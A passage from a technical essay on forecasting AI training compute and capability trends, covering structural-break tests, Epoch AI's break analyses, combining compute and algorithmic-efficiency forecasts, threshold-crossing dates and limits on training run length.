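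The next table shows forecasts of the example series for the end of 2028. The forecasts all assume a constant growth rate, a step variance of 0.32, and known noise variances. "Mostly measurement" attributes 90% of the step variance to measurement noise, and "mostly process" attributes 90% to level shocks. The middle row uses the measurement variance of 0.084 from Epoch AI's best grade and attributes the rest to level shocks.

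| Noise assumption | Central forecast (log<sub>10</sub> FLOP) | 90% interval | 90% factor, up or down | 99% factor, up or down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly measurement, normal | 28.4 | 27.2 to 29.7 | 18 | 94 |
| Mostly measurement, Student-t | 28.4 | 27.2 to 29.7 | 18 | 106 |
| Measurement variance from best grade, normal | 28.5 | 26.8 to 30.2 | 46 | 400 |
| Mostly process, normal | 28.6 | 26.6 to 30.6 | 95 | 1,200 |
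| Mostly process, Student-t | 28.6 | 26.7 to 30.5 | 87 | 2,000 |

The Student-t rows use the same filter estimates as the normal rows, but the dominant kind of future noise follows a Student-t distribution with four degrees of freedom and the same variance.

Changing the split moves the central forecast by a factor of 1.4 but makes the 90% interval five times as wide in each direction. Heavy tails hardly affect that interval and can narrow it slightly, because a Student-t distribution with the same variance puts more probability near its centre. They affect extreme outcomes more, raising the 99% factor from 1,200 to 2,000 if level shocks dominate.

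The split in the "mostly process" rows is hard to defend because it implies that compute estimates are within a factor of 1.6 of the truth 90% of the time, which is much more accurate than Epoch AI's best grade. The "mostly measurement" rows imply a factor of 4.2, which is plausible for record-setting models. A factor of 18 to 46 is therefore a more reasonable range for the 90% interval, as long as the growth rate stays constant.

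## Deciding whether the trend has broken

A margin of 18- to 46-fold for 2028 holds only if the growth rate stays constant. If the rate changed abruptly at some past date, a line fitted across that date describes neither period well. A forecaster therefore has to judge whether the trend has broken and how much of the older data to use.

### Tests for known and unknown dates

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break at a known date in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all n observations, then separate lines to the data before and after the date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement with what chance would produce:

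$$F = \frac{(RSS_0 - RSS_1 - RSS_2)/k}{(RSS_1 + RSS_2)/(n - 2k)}$$

RSS<sub>0</sub> is the sum of squared residuals for the single line, RSS<sub>1</sub> and RSS<sub>2</sub> are the sums for the two parts, and k is the number of constants in each line, which is two here. If there is no break and the errors are independent and normal, F follows the F distribution with k and n − 2k degrees of freedom.

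Fitting separate lines to the example series through 2022 and from 2023 onward lowers the sum of squared residuals from 0.351 to 0.248, which gives an F of 0.42. The 5% critical value is 19.0 because only two degrees of freedom remain, and the two lines would have to reduce the sum by 95% to reach it. With six points, the test can therefore detect only a very large break.

If the break date is unknown, the analyst can calculate F for every candidate date and take the largest value. Econometricians call this the sup-F or Quandt likelihood ratio test. They usually leave out the first and last 15% of dates, where one of the two lines would be fitted to very few points.

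The ordinary critical values are too low for this maximum. Ten independent 5% tests have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so they are far from independent, but the false-alarm rate is still well above 5%. Donald Andrews published suitable critical values in 1993. In large samples, the 5% value is about 8.7 instead of 3.8 when one constant can change, and 5.9 instead of 3.0 when two can. His tables do not cover regressions on a time trend. For those, an analyst can simulate many series without a break, repeat the search on each, and see how large the maximum F usually is.

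Choosing the break date by looking at a chart is also a search, even without any calculation. A Chow test at 2018 is valid only if the analyst had a reason to pick 2018 before seeing the compute data.

Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the method to several breaks in 1998. For each number of breaks, their procedure finds the dates that minimise the total squared residuals. With 100 observations and at least ten in each segment, there are 2,556 ways to place two breaks and 39,711 ways to place three. These all draw on at most 5,050 distinct segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and combine the results. The analyst then tests whether one more break improves the fit by more than searching for the best date would by chance, and stops adding breaks when it does not.

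All three methods assume that deviations from the trend fade. In a random walk with constant drift, a few large shocks in the same direction shift the series permanently, and a test on the levels will often report a break even though the underlying growth rate never changed. If shocks may be permanent, it is safer to test whether the average yearly change has shifted.

### The three eras of training compute

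Epoch AI's 2022 division of the history into three eras is the best-known claim about breaks in training compute. It found that compute doubled about every 20 months before deep learning, close to the pace of Moore's law. The six-month doubling began between 2010 and 2012. Epoch AI preferred 2010 to 2012, the year of AlexNet, because some models before AlexNet already had the key features of deep learning.

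This first break is hard to dispute because the growth rate rose from 0.18 to 0.60 orders of magnitude a year. Over a decade, that difference compounds to a factor of about 16,000, well beyond any plausible measurement error.

The claim of a large-scale era is different, because the six-month trend continued alongside it. This era consists of corporate models that used 100 to 1,000 times more compute than other models of the same year, with a doubling time of about ten months. Whether these models have their own trend depends on the rule for including them. Epoch AI tried several thresholds and found that the slope changed little, but it still called the three-era framing one of its more speculative contributions. At the two estimated rates, ordinary models would also catch up with the large ones after 8 to 12 years.

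### Epoch AI's 2024 tests

Two years later, with three times as many compute estimates, Epoch AI compared four curves for log compute. The first was a straight line. The second had a kink, where the slope changes without a jump in level. The third allowed both a jump and a new slope. The fourth was hyperbolic, which keeps accelerating and would become infinite at a finite date.

The main yardstick was the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises a model for each constant it estimates:

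$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

L is the maximum likelihood, k is now the total number of constants, and a lower BIC is better. Analysts often treat a difference of ten as very strong evidence. For each broken curve, Epoch AI chose the break date with the lowest BIC, excluding dates that would leave fewer than ten models on either side. It also ran a tenfold cross-validation, which fits each curve to nine-tenths of the models and measures its error on the rest. Finally, it repeated the analysis on 1,000 bootstrap samples.

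The results for frontier models (the running top ten, from 2010 to May 2024) were as follows:

| Curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Latest growth, times a year | Break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **With the AlphaGo systems** | | | | |
| Straight line | 239.3 | 0.74 | 5.3 | |
| Kink | 201.4 | 0.63 | 3.3 | January 2018 |
| Jump and new slope | 195.1 | 0.60 | 4.4 | June 2018 |
| Hyperbolic | 276.1 | 1.02 | | |
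| **Without them** | | | | |
| Straight line | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3 | |
| Kink | 201.5 | 0.51 | 4.2 | January 2018 |
| Jump and new slope | 203.2 | 0.54 | 4.8 | August 2018 |
| Hyperbolic | 261.6 | 0.76 | | |

Both broken curves had a lower BIC than the straight line in every bootstrap sample. Epoch AI's two headline rates after 2018, 4.2 times a year without the AlphaGo systems and 3.3 with them, both come from the kinked curve. When those systems are included, however, the curve with a jump has the lowest BIC, and its later rate is 4.4. Much of the apparent sensitivity to AlphaGo therefore comes from using a kinked curve, which has to bend sharply to pass near two very high points in 2017. A curve with a jump can drop to a lower level after them. AlphaGo Zero's compute was later revised downward, so the lower half of the table is the better guide.

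The date of the break is less certain than the break itself. The interval for the date runs from October 2016 to August 2019 for the curve with a kink, and from September 2014 to June 2020 for the curve with a jump. Epoch AI suggested, though not confidently, that developers before 2018 used far less compute than was available, so they could scale up quickly until runs above about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP required large dedicated clusters.

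For all notable models, no break fit robustly better than a straight line. The straight line had the lowest BIC (1,351.9), followed by hyperbolic growth (1,354.5), the kink (1,358.1) and the curve with a jump (1,361.3). The cross-validation errors were almost identical. In the bootstrap samples, the 90% interval for growth after the kink ran from 3.9 to more than 100,000 times a year, because the search sometimes placed the kink in late 2023 and fitted the last slope to a few months of widely scattered models.

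A change in the sample can look like a break in the trend. Training compute for the ten largest language models, for example, grew rapidly until about mid-2020, then slowed to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI attributes the change to language models starting well below the largest AI systems and catching up around the time of GPT-3. For Google DeepMind's top models, a fit with a jump had a BIC 34 points lower than a straight line but a higher cross-validation error (1.50 against 1.37), so Epoch AI kept the straight line.

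### How strong the evidence for a slowdown is

BIC assumes independent errors, but neighbouring errors in the running top ten are probably correlated, which can greatly reduce the kink's advantage. Without the AlphaGo systems, the kink's BIC is 20.9 lower than the straight line's. If the sample has around 100 models, the penalty for the kink's two extra constants is 9.2 points, so its better fit must lower its BIC by about 30 before the penalty. A correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors leaves a third of the information that independent errors would give, and the kink's advantage falls to about 3. With a correlation of 0.8, the straight line has the lower BIC. This rough calculation also counts the break date as one constant, although searching many dates gives a curve more freedom than that.

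The bootstrap's 100% success rate is weaker evidence of a break than it seems. Each sample is drawn with replacement from the original models at their original dates, so if a random walk happened to bend in 2018, nearly every sample would too. The bootstrap tests whether the result depends on a handful of models, but it doesn't test whether the same process would produce a bend if it ran again.

Drawing with replacement also makes breaks look better supported than they are, because repeated models count as new evidence. For notable models in the original data, the curve with a jump had a BIC 9.5 points higher (worse) than the line. That difference falls outside the 90% interval from the bootstrap samples, which ran from 13.1 points lower to 9.0 points higher. The curve with a jump had the lower BIC in 46% of those samples.

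Cross-validation provides weaker evidence of a break. Without the AlphaGo systems, adding a kink to the trend reduces the prediction error only from 0.53 to 0.51. If Epoch AI drew the ten groups at random, even this comparison is lenient, because the data used for fitting included models from around the same time as each held-out model.

Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with cut-offs from the running top 5 to the running top 20, and the model with a jump always had a lower BIC, by 38 to 53 points. These samples overlap heavily, so their agreement shows only that the choice of cut-off hardly matters. A slowdown around 2018 is still more likely than not, because growth was visibly faster before then, but the evidence is much weaker than a BIC difference of 20 or 40 normally implies.

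### Breaks and smooth drift in a short series

An abrupt break and a gradual change can be almost impossible to tell apart. Suppose log compute grows by 0.8 a year for three years and then by 0.4 for three. In a second history, the yearly steps decline steadily, from 0.85 to 0.35:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level with a break | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 2.80 | 3.20 | 3.60 |
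| Level with a steady decline | 0.85 | 1.60 | 2.25 | 2.80 | 3.25 | 3.60 |

The largest gap between the two histories is 0.15, half the 0.3 standard deviation of a good compute estimate. With that much noise and one observation a year, the true history would typically be only about 1.2 times as likely as the false one. Raising that ratio to 20 would take about 20 independent observations a year.

The models differ more in their forecasts than in their fits. Over the next three years, the broken trend implies 16-fold growth, while a drifting trend held at its latest growth rate implies about 11-fold. If the growth rate keeps declining, growth is less than threefold.

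Drift and breaks can each be mistaken for the other. A growth rate that drifts will often fail a test for constancy, and nothing special will have happened at the estimated "break date". Conversely, a single break of 0.3 in ten years produces the same mean squared annual change as a shock of 0.095 every year. A state-space model fitted to a history with that single break would estimate about as much drift as the earlier examples assumed, and would forecast small changes every year instead of a rare large one.

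Two kinds of model lie in between. In a regime-switching model, which James Hamilton popularized in economics in 1989, growth alternates between a few fixed rates, and the analyst calculates the probability of each after every observation. Suppose the possible rates are 0.70 and 0.40, with the measurement noise and level shocks used for the Kalman filter (0.3 and 0.2). If the analyst compares only the records at the start and end of the period, a real switch would typically produce a likelihood ratio in its favor of 1.2 after one year, 4 after three and 19 after five. If such switches happen about once a decade, the probability that one has happened would be around 30% after three years and 68% after five. This assumes that the analyst knows both rates and the date of the possible switch, so in practice detection takes longer.

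The other compromise keeps the drifting trend but gives its growth-rate shocks heavy tails. For example, the rate might have a 90% probability of staying the same each year and otherwise change by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.32. The variance is the same as for yearly shocks with a standard deviation of 0.1, but there is a 73% chance of no change in three years and a small chance of a large one. This reasonably describes a field in which spending plans usually hold but occasionally jump. Heavy-tailed growth shocks make the model respond more strongly to a large surprise, whereas Student-t measurement noise makes it discount one. After one surprising observation, the cause could be either a change in growth or measurement noise, and the next year's record is usually more informative than any test.

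### How long a fixed-weight model lags

The score-driven trend model lags after a break much as the Kalman filter does. The next table shows how it responds to an artificial break, with the same weights as before (0.65 for the level and 0.20 for the growth rate). Growth falls from 0.70 to 0.40, the data have no noise, and the model was exactly right until the break.

| Years after the break | Estimated growth rate | Share of the change absorbed | Three-year forecast too high by a factor of |
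|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0% | 7.9 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 20% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 43% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 62% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 77% | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 86% | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.42 | 93% | 1.3 |

The estimated growth rate reflects more than half of the change by the third year, but 90% of it only by the sixth. Doubling the growth-rate weight to 0.40 cuts the time to reach 90% to three years, but a measurement error of 0.3 would then move the estimated rate by 0.12 instead of 0.06. Using Student-t noise changes little here, because no forecast misses by more than 0.35.

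If the level jumps instead, the model wrongly attributes part of the jump to faster growth. When compute rises tenfold at once and then keeps growing at the old rate, the model with normal noise estimates a growth rate that is 0.23 too high after two years and still 0.10 too high after five. The Student-t version discounts the jump at first, but because the new level persists, its estimated growth rate is 0.21 too high after three years.

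### The dispute over acceleration since 2024

The most active argument about a break concerns capability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* analysed scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the only 17 models that set a record, tried 5,000 break dates, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The fitted lines rise by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

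The two-line model had a BIC of 47.0, compared with 50.4 for a single line. It had the lower BIC in about 80% of 2,000 resampled datasets. The 90% intervals are 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date.

This is moderate evidence of a break. The reported figures imply an F statistic of about 10 at the best-fitting date, above the Andrews critical value of 8.7, but that value applies to large samples without a trend. With 17 observations, each extra fitted constant adds 2.8 points to the BIC penalty. If searching 5,000 dates counts as even one more constant than Epoch AI included, the break model's advantage shrinks from 3.4 points to 0.6. Epoch AI also did not compare the break model with one in which growth accelerates smoothly.

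Epoch AI's later report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), made that comparison. It fitted eight curves, including quadratic, exponential and hyperbolic ones, to four measures of capability. One measure was the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI fitted each curve to early data and scored its predictions for the following six months, then added one observation and repeated the process. This is much closer to real forecasting than ordinary cross-validation is.

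Three of the four measures accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for all other models predicted these three measures best. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several smooth curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. The split also relies on hindsight, since nobody forecasting in early 2024 could have drawn it. The fourth measure, based on unusual programming tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only a year of data from before reasoning models.

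By September 2026, Epoch AI put the rates at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The fitted lines also help explain why the estimated break came in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. In September 2024, when those models came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, a gap worth nearly nine months of progress at the older rate. A trend made of two connected lines cannot jump, so the steeper line has to start early to reach the higher level. Extended backwards, the reasoning and non-reasoning lines cross in early February 2024. An estimated break in April 2024 is therefore compatible with a real change in September 2024.

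*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that modelling assumptions determine how far apart two scores on the index are, and that the acceleration in both the index and METR's time horizon may come from a shared measurement artefact. This matters for break tests because stretching the upper part of a scale can put a kink in a straight line. Agreement between two benchmark-based measures is also weaker evidence of acceleration if developers train models for the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. Epoch AI concedes part of this point, since the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

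Whether a trend appears to have broken can depend on the measure. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design experiments by comparing them with human experts on eight research tasks. Measured by how much less computing time a model needed to reach a given score, the best models' advantage doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months afterwards. Measured by final score in the same runs, it doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Such a difference can arise when long runs bring diminishing returns, because a slightly better score then corresponds to a large saving in time.

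There is also a claim of a second, more recent acceleration. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own version of the index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the figure was 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, and that METR thought growth in the comparison period might have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

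Whether this is a jump or a new slope depends on the unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Anthropic's Claude Mythos with no change in slope, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Epoch AI's public series shows no second break up to June 2026. Claude Fable 5, the last record-setter in Epoch's fit, scored 162.5, compared with 162.0 on the straight line.

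### Capability breaks do not identify their cause

Even if the capability trend has really broken, the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency may not have. In the second section's formula for yearly improvement, s = ag + b, s can rise because compute grows faster (g), better algorithms bring larger gains (b) or each unit of compute growth brings more improvement (a).

Suppose the earlier gain of 8.3 points a year came from effective compute growing by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, the total calculated in the first section. Each order of magnitude was then worth 7.3 points. At that rate, a gain of 15.5 points a year would require effective compute to grow by 2.11 orders of magnitude a year. To cause the whole acceleration by itself, training compute would have to grow nearly 50-fold a year, or algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 26-fold a year. The third possibility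 is that both series kept their old trends and each order of magnitude became worth 13.7 points.

The first explanation fits the data badly, since the example series rose by only 1.0 in the two years after 2023, or about threefold a year. METR was likewise confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the more recent acceleration at Anthropic. Choosing between the other two is harder. Epoch AI notes that several changes arrived within a few months of one another, including more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) after the main training run and much more computation while answering. Neither series includes computation at answer time, so an analyst who compares only training compute and scores would record its effect as algorithmic progress, even though the computation must be repeated for every question.

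The 1.85-fold speed-up in the index therefore does not justify multiplying the growth rate of either series by 1.85. A break in the index is a reason to look for one in the data on the inputs.

### A break in the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun now provides a longer history of efficiency gains than earlier sections described. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold gain. The 30% speed-up in record 12 came from FlexAttention, a newly released software tool for the part of a transformer that relates words to one another.

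An informal analysis of these records, posted in an online discussion, applied the sup-F test and found the strongest break at record 12. Each doubling of the record number cut training time by 43% before the break (a log-log slope of −0.80) and by 31% after it (a slope of −0.53). Nobody has reviewed the analysis, and an AI model wrote the available summary, so the result is at most a hint.

The test is also limited because it measures progress per record, and records did not arrive at a steady pace. If contributors began to submit smaller improvements separately, the slope would flatten even if training time kept falling at the same rate per month. A forecaster needs to run the same test against calendar time.

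There is nevertheless a plausible reason for a slowdown. METR classified most of the first 20 records as imports or adaptations of known techniques and only one as a new invention, whereas a third of later records were inventions. Over the whole contest, imported ideas produced a 6.7-fold gain, adapted ones 3.0-fold and invented ones 1.6-fold. The contest started from an old design and caught up with published research, just as language models caught up with the compute frontier, and such rapid early growth should not be extrapolated. METR also warns that the record omits failed attempts. It cites two estimates that put the yearly gain in compute efficiency over the whole period since GPT-2 in 2019 at only 1.6- to 1.7-fold, compared with more than sixfold a year in training time during the contest.

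### Forecasting after a suspected break

The simplest response to a break is to fit the model only to later data. This removes the bias from the old growth rate but leaves fewer observations. For yearly steps with standard deviation K, let m be the number of steps since the break, p the number before it and δ the change in the growth rate. Including the old data gives a more accurate estimate of the current rate on average if

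$$|\delta| < K\sqrt{\frac{1}{m} + \frac{1}{p}}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the two average growth rates, so old data become harmful once the true change exceeds one standard error. A test at the 5% level requires an estimated change of about two standard errors, so a break can justify dropping the old data without being statistically significant.

For the 2018 slowdown, keeping the older data and ignoring it are nearly equally good choices. With K = 0.39, six years of data after the break and eight before, the threshold is 0.21. Epoch AI estimated frontier growth of 6.9 times a year between 2010 and June 2020, and the preferred rate after 2018 is 4.2 times a year, a difference of 0.22 in log<sub>10</sub>. If the break was only three years ago and seven older years are available, the threshold rises to 0.27, so growth would have to fall from fivefold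 to below 2.7-fold a year before ignoring the older data was the better choice.

Down-weighting older data avoids the need to choose a break date. Each yearly step's weight is multiplied by λ, a number between 0 and 1, for every year of its age. At λ = 0.8, an estimate from a long series is as precise as an average of nine equally weighted steps, and three years after a break about half the total weight is on the new regime. At λ = 0.5, 88% of the weight is on the new regime after three years, but the estimate is only as precise as an average of three steps. A fixed-weight filter involves much the same trade-off.

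When the date or the type of break is uncertain, the forecaster can average over the possibilities instead of choosing one. An approximate weight for each candidate j is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\text{BIC}_j/2}}{\sum_i e^{-\text{BIC}_i/2}}$$

The candidates can include one curve for every possible break date as well as a curve with no break. Epoch AI published BICs only for the best date of each type, but averaging even these curves removes nearly all the sensitivity to two disputed data points, the AlphaGo systems. Without them, the curve with a kink gets 70% of the weight and the curve with a jump gets 30%, and the average growth rate is 4.4 times a year. With them, the curve with a jump gets 96%, and the average is 4.3. Choosing the kink in both cases would have given 4.2 without the AlphaGo systems and 3.3 with them.

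These weights depend on BIC's assumption of independent errors, and the straight line gets almost none of the total. Allowing for serial dependence would give the line more weight and move the average towards 5.3. Over three years, growth of 4.3 times a year multiplies compute by 80 and growth of 5.3 times a year by about 150, so the forecast distribution should include both rates instead of only their average.

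## Turning the fitted series into a forecast

Many forecasts concern effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. On a logarithmic scale the product becomes a sum, so the forecaster adds the central forecasts of the two series and then works out how their errors combine.

### Adding the two series

The variance of the sum depends on the variance of each forecast and on whether the two tend to miss in the same direction:

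$$\operatorname{Var}(\log_{10} E_t) = s_C^2 + s_A^2 + 2\rho\,s_C s_A$$

Here s<sub>C</sub> and s<sub>A</sub> are the standard deviations of the two forecast errors at the chosen horizon, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The last term is twice their covariance.

For the example series, the Kalman filter's central forecast of log compute at the end of 2028 is 28.50. The variance is 0.65, excluding measurement noise in the 2028 estimate because that noise doesn't affect how much compute a developer uses. Ho and colleagues estimate that log efficiency grows by 0.43 a year, which adds 1.29 over three years. The standard deviation has to be assumed, and 0.5 is within the range of 0.4 to 0.7 borrowed earlier from technology costs. Adding the compute forecast and the efficiency gain gives 29.79, or about 6 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP at 2025 efficiency, roughly 1,500 times the filter's level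 for 2025.

| Correlation of the two errors | Variance | 90% interval (log<sub>10</sub>) | Factor up or down |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.50 | 28.6 to 30.9 | 14 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.90 | 28.2 to 31.4 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 1.30 | 27.9 to 31.7 | 75 |

Shared investment would raise the correlation ρ, and errors in the compute estimates would lower it. The data aren't enough to determine ρ, so a forecaster should show the result for several values. Multiplying the upper ends of the two separate 90% intervals would give a margin of about 140, which is correct only if ρ equals one.

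### Simulating possible histories

Simulation can handle breaks, limits and skewed distributions, for which the variance formula is not enough. The analyst first draws the quantities that stay fixed within each simulated history: today's levels, today's growth rates and any estimated constants. The level and growth rate of a series should come from their joint distribution, because the filter's errors in the two are correlated.

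The analyst then draws shocks for each year. Two independent standard normal numbers, z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>, give a pair of shocks with correlation ρ:

$$\eta_C = \sigma_C z_1, \qquad \eta_A = \sigma_A\left(\rho z_1 + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,z_2\right)$$

Another draw determines whether a break occurs that year and, if so, the new growth rate. The analyst works forward year by year to produce one possible history, then repeats the process several thousand times.

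The spread of a forecast depends heavily on which quantities the analyst draws once per simulated history and which every year. Suppose the growth rate has a standard deviation of 0.23. If the analyst draws it once per history, it contributes 2.3 to the standard deviation of the level after ten years. Drawing it again each year reduces that contribution to 0.73, because good and bad years partly offset each other. A growth rate that is unknown but steady belongs with the quantities drawn once.

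The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated values in each year give that year's 90% interval. Fewer than 90% of the simulated histories stay inside these intervals for the whole forecast period. With 10,000 histories, an estimated probability of 10% has a sampling error of about 0.3 percentage points, so running more rarely improves a forecast whose assumptions are uncertain.

### Why threshold dates skew late

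The same histories give a distribution of dates at which a threshold is crossed. Some thresholds concern training compute alone. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed legal thresholds, such as the 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in the EU's AI Act, up to 2028. In Epoch AI's similar projections, the number of notable models above a given threshold grows at an increasing rate. A threshold meant to represent a capability has to be measured in effective compute, which also accounts for algorithmic efficiency.

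If a threshold is D orders of magnitude away and growth is a steady g orders of magnitude a year, the crossing takes D/g years. For a threshold 100,000 times above the 2025 level, D is 5. Growth of 0.63 for compute and 0.43 for efficiency gives a g of 1.06 and a crossing in 4.7 years, around September 2030. If the standard deviation of g is 0.23, its 90% interval is 0.69 to 1.44. The fast end brings the crossing forward by 1.2 years, while the slow end delays it by 2.6. The delay is larger, even though the interval for g is symmetric, because the crossing time is inversely proportional to g.

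Yearly shocks also add some skew, making the late tail of the crossing time longer than the early one. For a random walk in continuous time with known drift g and shock size K, the time to first cross a threshold at distance D follows an inverse Gaussian distribution with mean D/g and variance DK²/g³.

Breaks in the trend can matter more than either. Suppose growth is one order of magnitude a year, D is again 5, and each year begins with a 10% chance that growth halves for good. In 59% of cases, growth doesn't halve before the crossing, which takes five years. In the rest, the crossing takes between six and ten years, so the median is five years and the mean is 6.3. If growth were equally likely to double, the mean would still exceed five years, because an immediate doubling saves two and a half years while an immediate halving adds five.

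Some simulated histories never cross the threshold, especially if the model includes a ceiling. They still have to be included in the denominator when calculating the probability of crossing by a given date. Until January 2024, Epoch AI scaled the arrival probabilities in one of its forecasts to sum to 100% within this century, which hid the late and missing arrivals.

### When efficiency depends on compute

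The методs above treat the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency as separate inputs. They may not be, because the second section gave evidence that efficiency gains grow with scale. A forecast can go wrong here in two ways.

One mistake is to count the benefit of scale twice. In the earlier notation, loss falls as C<sup>−p</sup> for an old design and C<sup>−q</sup> for a new one, with p/q at a hypothetical 0.85. If the new design's compute grows fivefold a year for three years, it rises by 2.10 orders of magnitude. The old design would need 2.10/0.85, or 2.47, orders of magnitude to match the improvement. The larger figure correctly measures growth in effective compute in the old design's units. But a forecaster who converts it into performance using the new design's steeper returns to compute will overstate the improvement by 18%, because those returns already include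 the gain.

The other mistake appears when compute leaves its trend. While compute keeps growing at the old rate, it makes no difference to the total how much of the efficiency growth depends on it. The table shows what happens if compute growth halves from 0.70 to 0.35 a year and efficiency had been growing at 0.43:

| Source of efficiency growth | Efficiency growth after slowdown | Effective compute growth | Growth over three years |
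|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 0.43 | 0.78 | 220-fold |
| Half depends on compute | 0.32 | 0.67 | 100-fold |
| All depends on compute | 0.22 | 0.57 | 50-fold |

Without the slowdown, growth over three years would be about 2,500-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates efficiency separately would therefore miss up to a factor of four of the reduction in growth.

Algorithmic efficiency can depend on compute even if efficiency gains don't vary with scale, because researchers need compute for experiments. In the ideas-production equation that Erdil and colleagues fitted, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast as research input. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses experimental compute as the only research input. That assumption corresponds to the last row of the table if experimental and training compute slow together.

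The efficiency forecast depends on the choice of inputs. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that puts r at about 0.95. If experimental compute is the only input and grows fivefold a year, efficiency should improve 4.6-fold a year. Giving human researchers two-thirds of the weight, with staff growing 1.6-fold a year, lowers this to 2.2-fold. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold lies between the two. With researchers included, halving compute growth would reduce efficiency growth by only about a third.

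There is also a delay. After a slowdown, efficiency growth approaches its new rate with a half-life of roughly

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\lambda\,g_I}$$

where λ is the exponent on research input and g<sub>I</sub> is the input's growth rate in natural logarithms. With a hypothetical λ of 0.5 and fivefold growth the half-life is ten months, but halving g<sub>I</sub> doubles it. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this transition on the grounds that it takes only months. With a λ as low as 0.5, efficiency would keep some of its old momentum for several years.

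AI systems may also become a research input. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help find better algorithms. By their rough calibration, progress would accelerate with no growth in compute or staff if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and think it has been rising. They also point out that algorithmic progress has so far depended on continued growth in compute. Extrapolating the efficiency trend can therefore overestimate progress if compute growth slows, or underestimate it if the loop strengthens.

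Better data from developers would help forecasters choose between these models. According to Zvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI published in November 2026 how its pretraining perplexity, a measure of error in predicting text, had improved over time. Turning this record into an efficiency series would also require the compute used for each point, since perplexity can fall because of more compute or better algorithms.

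### Limits from outside the series

Past data may show steady growth right up to a physical or financial limit. The simplest way to include such a limit in a forecast is to change the growth rate. Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run, so its logarithmic growth rate is the sum of theirs. When one factor stops growing, the growth rate of compute falls by the amount that factor contributed.

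Run length is the best-documented case. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and estimates that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. A simple derivation gives the same limit. Suppose a developer wants a model by a fixed date, and the run uses the algorithms and chips available when it starts. A run of length L gets more training time but has to start earlier, with worse technology, so its effective compute is proportional to

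$$L\,e^{-gL}$$

which is largest at L = 1/g. Here g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and hardware price-performance in natural logarithms. With algorithms improving threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, g is 1.40 and the best length is 8.6 months, Epoch AI's central estimate.

Epoch AI then drew repeatedly from the uncertain trend in run length and the uncertain limit, and recorded the date when the two met. The central date was May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. As expected, the interval is skewed toward later dates, extending 21 months before the central date and 28 months after it.

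Once run length stops growing, fivefold yearly growth in compute would fall to 3.6-fold unless developers compensated, which they could do with more chips. If the slowdown began in May 2027, the largest run at the end of 2028 would be about 1.7 times smaller than under continued fivefold growth. Epoch AI attributes a larger share of scaling since 2018 to run length, about a third, which would imply a fall to 2.9-fold. In the joint forecast, fast efficiency growth would slightly reduce the compute of each run, because the formula gives a best run length of only 5.7 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year.

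Spending rarely stops at a wall, so a gradual limit is more realistic. In its Direct Approach forecast, Epoch AI replaces an uncapped quantity v that has a ceiling l with

$$\kappa(v,l) = l\left(1 - e^{-v/l}\right)$$

Growth is 95% of its uncapped rate when v is a tenth of the ceiling, 58% when v equals the ceiling, and 16% when v is three times the ceiling.

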